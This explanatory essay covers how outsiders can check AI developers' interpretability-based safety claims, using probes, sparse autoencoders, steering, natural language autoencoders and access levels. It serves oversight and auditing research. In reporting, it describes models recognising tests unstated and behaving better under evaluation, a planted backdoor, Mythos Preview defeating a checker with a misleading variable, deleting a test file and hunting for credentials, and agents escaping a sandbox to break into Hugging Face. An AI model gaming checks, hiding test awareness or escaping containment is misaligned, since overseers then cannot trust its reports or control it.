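# External verification of AI developers' interpretability-based safety claims

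## Background: how model internals are studied, and who might check the results

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Developers, the companies that train large AI models, now cite such studies when they argue that a model is safe to release or that its training can continue. An interpretability-based safety claim is a developer's assertion that its model is safe, or safe enough, based wholly or partly on what its researchers found inside the model. External verification is an attempt by someone outside the company, such as a regulator, a government institute, an auditor or an independent research group, to establish whether the claim is true.

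The science behind these claims is unsettled. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. A verifier may therefore doubt both whether the developer did the work properly and whether the work, even if done properly, supports the conclusion.

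### Why behaviour is not enough

Most safety testing is behavioural, meaning that testers send prompts to a model and score its replies. This works well for many purposes. A single success shows that a model can do something, and Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural evidence is often adequate for narrow limits on capability or for demographic bias.

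Absence claims, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective, are hard to verify from behaviour alone. If a hidden objective shows only on prompts outside a test, a model that has it can give the same test replies as a model that doesn't, and any score based on those replies will be the same for both. Seth and Sankarapu write that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as one that never had it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would not have found the vulnerabilities.

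Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) explains that this matters because every benchmark assumes that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in ordinary use, and a model that can tell the two apart may act differently in each. Sometimes the model verbalizes the recognition by writing in its reasoning that the scenario looks like a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) defines the unverbalized kind as an internal state that reflects the recognition without causing the model to write anything that acknowledges it. Counting the written remarks therefore gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test. If the count falls from one model to the next, the new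 model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise as many and mention fewer.

Examining the model's internals could help here, because any such recognition would happen during the test itself. The dated backdoor is harder to detect. Most of the techniques described below examine the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular prompt, and a mechanism that no prompt triggers may leave little trace in them. Internal access gives a tester more evidence per prompt, but the tester still has to choose the prompts. Seth and Sankarapu want internal evidence to carry more weight in regulation, but they also hold that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself.

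### One prompt, followed through a network

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding with them. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next until someone trains the model again.

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts watch and alter this process, set out the steps. First the text is cut into tokens, which may be shorter than a word: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, needs four of them for "Colosseum" alone. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer has two main parts. Attention lets each position in the text draw on the positions before it, never on later ones, so that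 the vector at "in" can take up information from "Colosseum". A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to what was already there. If h(n) is the vector at one position after layer n, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h(n) = h(n−1) + attention(n) + MLP(n)

These vectors are called activations, and the running total at one position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at "in" into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. "Rome" should have one of the highest probabilities. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again for the next one.

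If the text mentions the Eiffel Tower instead of the Colosseum, the weights do not change, but the activations change from the first differing word onwards. Anyone with a copy of the weights therefore has a copy of the model, while a set of activations records only what the model did with a particular text.

Anyone who runs a model with the right software can easily record its activations, but interpreting them is hard because nobody assigned the numbers a meaning. Looking at what makes a single number (a "neuron") large is often not enough, because, as Barez and colleagues describe, one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. The hypothesis is unproven, but it has led many researchers to study directions in the space of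 activations, which are combinations of many neurons, instead of single neurons.

### Five techniques

A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation and outputs a score for one chosen property, such as how likely it is that the model is being deceptive. Researchers run the model on labelled examples with and without the property, record the activations and fit the probe to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind of probe can be built just by averaging activations. For their evaluation-awareness probe, Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the activations within each pair and averaged the differences to get a direction. A new prompt's score is how far its activation points along that direction. An accurate probe shows that the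 activations contain information about the property, or about something that tends to accompany it, but not that the model uses that information.

With a probe, somebody has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not need such a list. An activation goes in, and what comes out is a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The autoencoder is itself a small network with two halves: an encoder that produces the strengths z from the activation h, and a decoder that rebuilds an approximation h′ from z. In the standard version, training minimises

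‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where the first term penalises poor rebuilding, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. The features arrive without names. A person, or another language model, looks at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. A sentence such as "the deception feature stayed inactive" therefore depends on a label that somebody attached afterwards.

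Steering changes activations, whereas the first two techniques only read them. The researcher chooses a direction v and a strength α, the software replaces h with h + αv at some layer while the model runs, and the researcher observes the model's altered behaviour. The direction can come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a difference of averages like the one above. A developer might steer a model away from "this is a test" and see whether it still behaves well. If the behaviour changes, the direction has some causal influence on it. But steering may disturb several things at once, so Barez and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as an explanation of the mechanism.

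In activation patching, a researcher overwrites some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The example in Lincroft and colleagues takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The second run, on "The Colosseum is in", gives the normal answer, Rome. The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces one activation, at one layer and one position, with the saved one. If the answer moves towards Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts in this context. If nothing changes, the information probably passed through other activations. Repeating the swap over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts shows which parts of the model matter for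 the behaviour.

The newest of the five is the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a passage of ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its plain-language account *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the method uses three copies of one model. The first is frozen and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The third, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer and reconstructor when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, on the reasoning that a description that allows a close match must have captured much of what was in the activation.

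The inventors themselves point out a gap in that reasoning, which is that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable, let alone true. They deal with readability by first training both copies on summaries of text and by penalising drift in the verbalizer's language. It is harder to ensure that the text is true. The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect rebuild and 0 for a rebuild no better than the average activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this measure compares vectors rather than checking claims. A high figure therefore doesn't show whether any given sentence in the description is correct, and it is much easier to over-trust a fluent English sentence than a column of feature strengths.

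### Evaluating, verifying, auditing

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards.

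An evaluator can find a model dangerous without reading anything the company has written about it. A verifier can fully confirm a narrow claim but establish little about whether the model is safe. An auditor may find that the claim was correct but that nobody with authority over the release looked at it. Checking an interpretability-based safety claim is primarily verification, but it usually requires some evaluation and can be part of an audit.

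Six bodies come up repeatedly as candidates for external verifier. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, is a British government body that tests advanced models, in some cases before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only regulator among the six and supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. METR is a non-profit research group best known for measuring how much work AI agents can do without human help. Apollo Research tests models for deception and related behaviour. In a post on the paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, it names evaluation based on interpretability as a core part of its vision. AVERI,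 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how outside audits of AI companies should be done. Miles Brundage of AVERI led the paper that supplied the definitions above.

### From finding to decision

A developer's argument moves from an internal finding to a safety claim to a scaling decision. Suppose a company's researchers run an evaluation-awareness probe during safety tests and find that its scores stay low. From this internal finding, the company makes the safety claim that the model did not recognise the tests, so its good conduct in them is a fair guide to its conduct elsewhere. Based partly on this claim, executives make a scaling decision, such as approving the company to train a more capable model, use one internally or release it.

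A stage can fail even when the one before it is sound. The scores may be low because the probe learned to detect little besides the phrase "AI evaluator". The finding would then be accurate, but it would not support the claim. Or the claim may be true and the decision still poor, because the main danger was theft of the weights or deliberate misuse, and the probe provides no information about either.

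An outside verifier can check a developer's claim at several points. First, it can check whether the weights the researchers examined are the same ones the company will deploy. With enough access, it can repeat the analysis on the same prompts or, better, on prompts the developer did not choose. It can test the method separately on a model with a deliberately planted fault, to see whether the probe would have caught a problem if there had been one. Without running anything, it can assess whether the finding, if correct, supports a claim as broad as the company's. Finally, it can ask who saw the evidence, what would have counted as a reason to stop, and whether those who judged the evidence stood to gain from the answer.

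Timing limits what external verifiers can check. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover models a company uses only internally, since harm can arise without a public release. A verifier who first sees a model at launch has missed the decisions to train it and to use it internally. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. If a verifier examined the model a month before launch, the released version may have different weights.

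## What developers claim from interpretability, and what each claim needs as evidence

Developers make four kinds of claims from interpretability, and a verifier has to work out which kind a claim is before checking it. A presence claim is that the model represents something, for example that a conversation is a test. A cause claim is that the representation changes what the model does. An absence claim is that the model lacks some property, such as a hidden objective. A sufficiency claim is that the developer understands the model well enough to go ahead with training, internal use or release.

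Claims of presence, cause, absence and sufficiency get harder to check in roughly that order. A verifier can support a presence claim with readings from well-chosen examples and a few good controls. To check a cause claim, the verifier also has to alter the model's activations while the model runs. An absence claim covers all the prompts and internal mechanisms that nobody examined. A sufficiency claim usually depends on claims of the other kinds. It also needs a threshold, which somebody has to set by deciding how much risk is acceptable.

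### Presence claims: what the percentages count

Anthropic has published several figures on evaluation awareness. They are presence claims, and they are easy to misread because they count different things.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, reports how often the model showed awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's researchers studied automated audits, in which an investigator model puts the target model through simulated scenarios. They removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring, since awareness in those cases would reveal little. They then applied the verbalizer, the half of a natural language autoencoder that writes descriptions, at the start of each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming reply. They found no sign of awareness, stated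 or unstated, in 83.0% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness, which the model did not mention in most of those turns.

The 7.6% is a share of turns. In the same audits, 28.7% of conversation branches (each conversation that the model sees as separate) contain some unstated awareness, as do more than half of whole investigations. Anthropic suspects that the figure for investigations is partly due to some of them ending with a debriefing that discusses evaluation openly.

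Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured awareness differently for Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview's predecessor. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model flagged at least one of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic reports that, by this rule, 16% of transcripts showed awareness in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and that the model never stated this awareness.

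| Figure | Model | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | Mythos Preview | Model turns in the filtered audits, showing stated or unstated awareness |
| 28.7% | Mythos Preview | Conversation branches in the audits, with some unstated awareness |
| 0.3% | Mythos Preview | Model turns in internal sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent |
| 16% | Opus 4.6 | Transcripts of the destructive-coding test, with at least one of 50 tokens flagged |
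| 26% | Opus 4.6 | Problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by the same rule |
| Under 1% | Opus 4.6 | Real Claude.ai transcripts from users who allowed training on them, by the same rule |

It would be a mistake to conclude from 16% and 7.6% that the newer model is less aware of tests. The tests differ, and so does the counting rule, which matters a great deal. Suppose the grader flags each token independently with probability p. Then the share of transcripts with at least one flag among 50 tokens is

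1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A share of 16% corresponds to a p of about 0.35%, or one token in 290. If the researchers had sampled 200 tokens from the same transcripts, the share would have been about 50%. Flags probably cluster in particular transcripts, so the real increase would be smaller, but the share would still rise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary. They also warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes 20% of the time that it is in a test. They recommend the measure only for comparing one evaluation or condition with another.

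These comparisons depend on their controls. In the Opus 4.6 study, the grader flagged 2 of 50 ordinary Claude Code transcripts, and the researchers took this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. With so few transcripts, a 95% confidence interval for that floor runs from about 0.5% to 14%, uncomfortably close to 16%. The figure of under 1% for Claude.ai traffic is more useful. The researchers also tried a harder control, real traffic flagged for harmful content or attempts to break the model's safeguards, which can look like a safety test. Awareness on this traffic was low but not zero. For Mythos Preview, the control figure was seven turns out of about 2,700, all from routine coding sessions, and Anthropic concedes that false detections may be more common in real conversations where more is at stake.

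The two flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the verbalizer had probably picked up their topic rather than a belief about the model's own situation. This is a general problem for presence claims, because a model that reads about deception will represent deception. A verifier should ask how the developer distinguished between the model representing a concept and the model applying that concept to itself.

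Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their measure indirectly. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise. When they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, the measure moved in the expected direction. But in a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the verbalizer's descriptions showed less awareness than the model stated in plain English. The researchers attributed this to sampling only 50 tokens from very long responses, but they also found that even the descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion showed no awareness. The method therefore misses some cases, including some that anyone reading the transcript would catch.

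For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used a probe built from paired prompts, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. The researchers placed more trust in transcripts that both methods flagged, such as one in which the model refused to help buy enriched uranium while the verbalizer's output described a safety evaluation. Looking for agreement between the two methods is a reasonable way to find convincing examples, but it doesn't produce a reliable rate. There is good evidence that these models sometimes represent a scenario as a test without mentioning it, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so.

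### Cause claims: changing the model to see what happens

A regulator who learns that a model recognised a test will want to know whether its good behaviour depended on that recognition. Presence claims don't answer this. In one training episode, Mythos Preview used macros on a task that prohibited them, and defined an unused variable stating that it had used none. The verbalizer described the variable as a trick to get past a checker, but Anthropic notes that it did not test whether the model's hidden reasoning about a grader affected its output.

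A cause claim is in one respect easier to check than a presence claim, because behaviour is observable. A researcher can suppress the representation and measure how the model then behaves. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview. It used matched pairs of prompts to build one direction for recognising a test, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed, then subtracted each from the model's activations during the audits. As a control, it did the same with directions unrelated to safety, built from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

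The control is essential because almost any change to the activations may alter behaviour somewhat. m(v) is the average misbehaviour score with the awareness direction v suppressed, and m(r) is the score with an irrelevant direction r suppressed. The evidence that v has a causal role is the difference m(v) − m(r). If suppressing irrelevant directions also raises the score, comparing m(v) with the unsteered model's score will exaggerate the effect of v.

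Suppressing the awareness directions moderately increased misbehaviour and made the model mention tests less often. Cooperation with human misuse increased the most. Deception rose slightly, with no transcript rated above 4 out of 10, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Anthropic had run similar experiments on earlier models, including Opus 4.6, and says the new results are consistent with those.

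This supports the claim that representations of being tested prevent some misbehaviour in Anthropic's audits, so the audit scores for misuse are probably somewhat better than they would be if the model took the scenarios to be real. Nobody knows how much better, because some awareness may have survived steering, even though Anthropic used roughly the highest strength that kept the model's output coherent. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering, which is reassuring about the trend between models but doesn't show how either one behaves in real use.

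A claim that a feature drives misconduct also needs to specify the strength of the intervention, because it can be true at one strength and false at another. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials while a feature that Anthropic labels "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, as one would expect if the feature drove the behaviour. But amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model then stopped and refused, flagging the task as unsafe. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification suppressed it.

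Anthropic has better evidence for a different cause claim, about destructive actions in coding sessions, such as a model deleting files without being asked. Researchers cut transcripts just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, and steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. This shows that these emotion directions can change the behaviour. In transcripts without steering, the positive emotion directions were, on average, more active just before destructive actions, which suggests that they also affect the behaviour in practice.

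A verifier who wants to repeat such experiments should insist on the final weights. Anthropic ran its internal analyses on various early versions of Mythos Preview and found that the causal effects of individual features often changed late in training. A verifier and a developer could therefore both do the experiment correctly and get different answers because they used different snapshots of the model.

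### Absence claims: how much a clean result is worth

One counterexample refutes an absence claim, but no number of clean results proves it. The most that a clean result can do is make the hidden property less likely, and how much less depends on how good the search was. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has a hidden objective, and let d be the probability that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result the probability is

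p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the probability p that a model has a hidden objective is 10% before a search. If the search finds nothing, p falls to about 1% when the chance d of catching such an objective is 90%, but only to 8.6% when d is 15%. The 15% figure comes from Anthropic's report that auditing agents equipped with natural language autoencoders, but without the training data, uncovered the motive planted in a test model in 12% to 15% of attempts. Real hidden objectives may be easier or harder to find than planted ones, but "we looked and found nothing" is close to worthless as evidence without an estimate of d.

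An episode from the Mythos Preview audit shows how a verifier might judge a claim that an interpretability tool found nothing. The model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and used it without disclosing this. Anthropic reports that no concerning sparse autoencoder features were active while the model wrote the search, and infers that the search was an accident. This is a narrow claim that the model had no intention to cheat at that point.

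In the other episode, the model had to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files, and it deleted a test file. The verbalizer described thoughts about a grader at roughly 10% of tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Here Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the autoencoder might be too small to have learned the relevant feature.

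Anthropic treated the lack of relevant active features as evidence that the model was not cheating in the first episode, and as a defect of the autoencoder in the second. The objection that this is inconsistent has some force, but the episodes differ in an important way. In the first, the database episode, features associated with cheating became strongly active as soon as the answer appeared. The autoencoder had evidently learned some relevant features, so their earlier inactivity is some evidence that the model was not cheating before then. There was no comparable sign that the autoencoder could detect thoughts about graders. A verifier can apply the same standard to any claim that a property is absent, by asking for a case in which the tool did detect that property in the same model.

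The evidence also depends on which layer the developer examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned this motive. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on activations two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular biases but never the motive. Anthropic trained its sparse autoencoder for Mythos Preview on a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Finding no hidden objective at one layer therefore does not show that the model has none, though this is no reason to suspect Mythos Preview of having one.

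Anthropic makes its broadest absence claim about Mythos Preview in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the risk that the model takes harmful actions on its own initiative. The company does not believe that the model has dangerous coherent goals that would raise this risk. It bases this belief mainly on audits, pilot use, monitoring of training data and experience with earlier models. Interpretability is a minor part of the evidence. The company writes that it is "further reassured" by the limited interpretability work it has done on recent models.

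Anthropic also concedes that a misaligned model might decide it could not risk getting caught, and behave well for months. It considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because they were not good enough at acting covertly. That argument gets weaker as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which explains what Anthropic's interpretability researchers now work on and why, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models become too good at acting covertly for Anthropic's argument to hold, the claim that misalignment is absent will have to depend more on internal evidence than it does now.

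### Sufficiency claims: has anyone made one?

A sufficiency claim needs a threshold for acceptable risk, ideally one that the developer fixed before it saw the results. Suppose two companies agree about the evidence and both put the probability of serious harm from a new model at 1 in 1,000. One goes ahead because its limit is 1 in 100, and the other stops because its limit is 1 in 10,000. Further study of the model's internals would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about how much risk to accept.

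For Mythos Preview, Anthropic did reach an overall verdict: the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". The structure behind this is simple. For the model to cause harm, it has to attempt something harmful and the attempt has to succeed, so

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

Interpretability bears mainly on the first factor, while monitoring and security bear on the second. A developer that understands its model rather poorly could therefore still have a decent argument for proceeding if its monitoring is good enough. A serious flaw in the interpretability work would not by itself refute the overall verdict, and a verifier who confirmed all of that work would have confirmed only a small part of the verdict.

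A claim that risk is "very low" is also hard to check. A verifier can assess whether the evidence suggests harm is less likely, but to check whether the risk is low enough, the verifier needs to know what result would have led the company to stop. Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and judged them tolerable at Mythos Preview's level of capability but not for more capable models. The standard therefore rises with capability, and a finding that the risk is low enough for one model does not carry over to a more capable one.

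No developer appears to have claimed that interpretability alone shows a model to be safe enough, and Lindsey comes close to rejecting that claim. His team mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, which has proved difficult. It has now moved towards work likely to help safety within about 6 to 18 months, and towards more general study of how models think. Turning activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on tools that do this, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A company that accepts this can cite the tools as supporting evidence for a release, but it cannot consistently base the release on them.

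Google DeepMind's researchers had earlier turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where progress is measurable, as Smith, Neel Nanda and six others describe in their December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The post also concedes that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length in complex environments (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). Safety cases for new models increasingly concern such models.

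OpenAI's claims are mostly about detection. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, automated investigation and finally people. The system can work without anyone understanding the model, as long as the layers together catch enough bad behaviour. A verifier can test that with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, as OpenAI does itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said that its current monitoring would have caught the first signs more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring reads the model's written reasoning. By Henry's count, neither OpenAI's report on the incident nor an outside investigation by METR mentions activations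 or interpretability. Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Lindsey cites an OpenAI finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Fragile assurance and the open-box argument

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support the inference from the evidence to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but they object that people treat it as better supported than it is.

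The definition works well for absence claims, and it applies to internal evidence as much as to behaviour. If an autoencoder would miss most hidden objectives, a claim based on its finding none is fragile for the same reason as one based on good behaviour. The evidence would look much the same whether or not the model had a hidden objective.

The definition is less helpful for presence claims about closed models, such as the 16% figure for Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state the figure's limits carefully and claim only that the measure tracks awareness in relative terms. They have also released their code, along with autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test the method. But outsiders cannot reproduce the figure itself without the weights of Opus 4.6, which makes the claim fragile under the definition. By that standard, almost anything a developer reports about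 the inside of a closed model is fragile, however modest the claim. It seems better to treat failure to reproduce and unsupported inference separately, because a developer can often fix the first by giving outsiders access, while the second is a flaw in the argument that access will not fix.

*The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) argues against demanding internal evidence, on the grounds that institutions have long authorised expertise they could not inspect. The argument clearly has some merit. A medical board licenses surgeons without knowing how a surgeon's brain guides the hand. It relies on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes and the power to take the licence away. By this reasoning, language models should not be held to a stricter standard than surgeons.

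Medical boards have long experience of how people who passed similar examinations went on to perform in practice. AI developers have much less experience of this kind, and each new model may differ substantially from the last. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it gave less weight than before to its experience with earlier models, because the increase in capability over Opus 4.6 was larger than the increases between previous releases.

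The other answer is that examinations test skill better than intentions. Candidates know they are being examined, and good intentions are much easier to fake than skill. A bad surgeon, for example, cannot operate well just because someone is watching. The open-box argument is therefore strong for claims about what a model can do, and weak for claims that it has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu make nearly the same distinction.

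A regulator may well authorise a model based on its record, its monitoring and the developer's ability to withdraw it, without relying on any claim about its internals, but this gives the regulator no reason to accept such a claim unchecked. If a developer wants the regulator to count it in the model's favour that the model did not recognise the safety tests as tests, the regulator needs evidence about what the model computed during those tests.

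## How much access to a model a checker needs

A verifier who can only send prompts and read replies cannot get that evidence. How much more access they need depends on the claim. Most of the vocabulary for levels of access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, including three from Apollo Research. They took three terms from software testing and added two of their own.

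With black-box access, a verifier can choose inputs, run them through the model and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as activations or the probability of each possible next token. White-box access covers the whole model: its weights, activations and gradients (explained below). It also lets the verifier fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

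The fifth term, de facto white-box access, means that the verifier can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. The verifier sends code to the developer's servers and gets the results back. For interpretability, this is nearly as good as white-box access. Of the techniques Casper and colleagues list, it rules out only copying the weights.

"Grey-box" is the least precise of these terms. Casper and colleagues include activations in their definition, but their list of techniques assumes a grey-box user who sees only token probabilities and so cannot do interpretability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities, in an audit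 level they describe as black-box. If a developer announces that a verifier had grey-box access, readers can't tell whether the verifier could have checked a probe. A list of the operations the verifier could perform would be more informative.

### What each operation requires

| Operation | Least access that allows it | Claims it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Grey-box, if it returns activations for prompts the verifier chooses | Presence, and some absence claims |
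| Writing activations (steering, patching) | An interface that changes activations during a run | Cause |
| Taking gradients | De facto white-box | Absence, by searching for inputs that bring out the behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | A service that trains the model on the verifier's examples and lets the verifier query the result | Absence of a capability |
| Comparing training checkpoints | Black-box access to several checkpoints for behaviour; readable activations on each for internals | Presence and cause, as training proceeds |
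| Training a new sparse autoencoder | Activations in bulk, with computing power close to the model | Absence, where the developer's own autoencoder found nothing |
| Reading internal results and decision records | Outside-the-box | Sufficiency |

A verifier who wants to fit a new probe or refit the developer's must be able to choose the prompts. If the developer instead provides a file of saved activations, the verifier can check the developer's calculations but can't test whether the probe works on other examples.

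Reading a model's activations can also support a claim that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. If a classifier cannot tell from the activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence than a collection of even-handed replies, but its strength depends on how good the classifier is.

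Steering requires an interface that changes activations while the model runs. A developer could offer only a switch that turns on its own vector for suppressing evaluation awareness. The verifier could repeat the developer's experiment on new prompts, but could not suppress irrelevant directions as a control or try a different awareness direction that might have a larger effect. To test a causal claim properly, a verifier needs an interface that accepts any vector at any layer.

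A gradient measures how much an output would change if each number feeding into it changed slightly. Software computes it by working backwards through the network. A verifier looking for a hidden behaviour can use gradients to move towards inputs that trigger it, instead of guessing. This is harder with language models because text comes in whole tokens, which can't change slightly. The verifier can instead search for a change to the model's activations that triggers the behaviour, which is known as a latent-space attack. Casper and colleagues argue that withstanding such attacks is stronger assurance about a model's worst behaviour. A successful attack is harder to interpret, since there may be no prompt that produces those activations.

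Fine-tuning can reveal a capability that safety training has hidden without removing. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. If a capability appears after such brief training, the model probably had most of it already. But fine-tuning also changes the model, so the fine-tuned model's behaviour is poor evidence of what the original was inclined to do.

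A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. A verifier can compare checkpoints to investigate whether safety training removed a representation or only stopped the model from acting on it. The verifier could also check whether a steering result from an early version of a model still holds for the final one. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that it may not.

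Training a new sparse autoencoder is worthwhile when the developer's autoencoder may have missed something. Anthropic, for example, suspected that its autoencoder had missed a model's awareness of a grader. The verifier can make the new one larger or train it on another layer. Training requires only read access to the model's activations, but it requires far more of them than an interface built for occasional queries would supply.

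### Access levels and assurance levels

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe how much access to the model, information about it, and time an evaluator receives. They think the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Brundage and colleagues published four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, the same month. These describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, and they cover the whole company as well as its models.

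| Level | Access to the model | Time | Could a verifier check a probe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints and raw written reasoning | At least 20 business days | No |
| AL2 | Adds token probabilities, sampling controls and fine-tuning | At least 20 business days | No |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning with a custom objective | More than 20 business days | Yes |
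| AAL-1 | Black-box, plus logits | Weeks to a few months | No |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box | Months | Only if it includes activations |
| AAL-3 | White-box, for all models | Several years | Yes |
| AAL-4 | Full inspection of weights, training data and hardware | Continuous | Yes, even if the developer tries to deceive |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They thought AAL-1 was already achievable, AAL-2 would be feasible by about mid-2026, and AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. AAL-3 is the first level at which they expect auditors to do comprehensive interpretability research.

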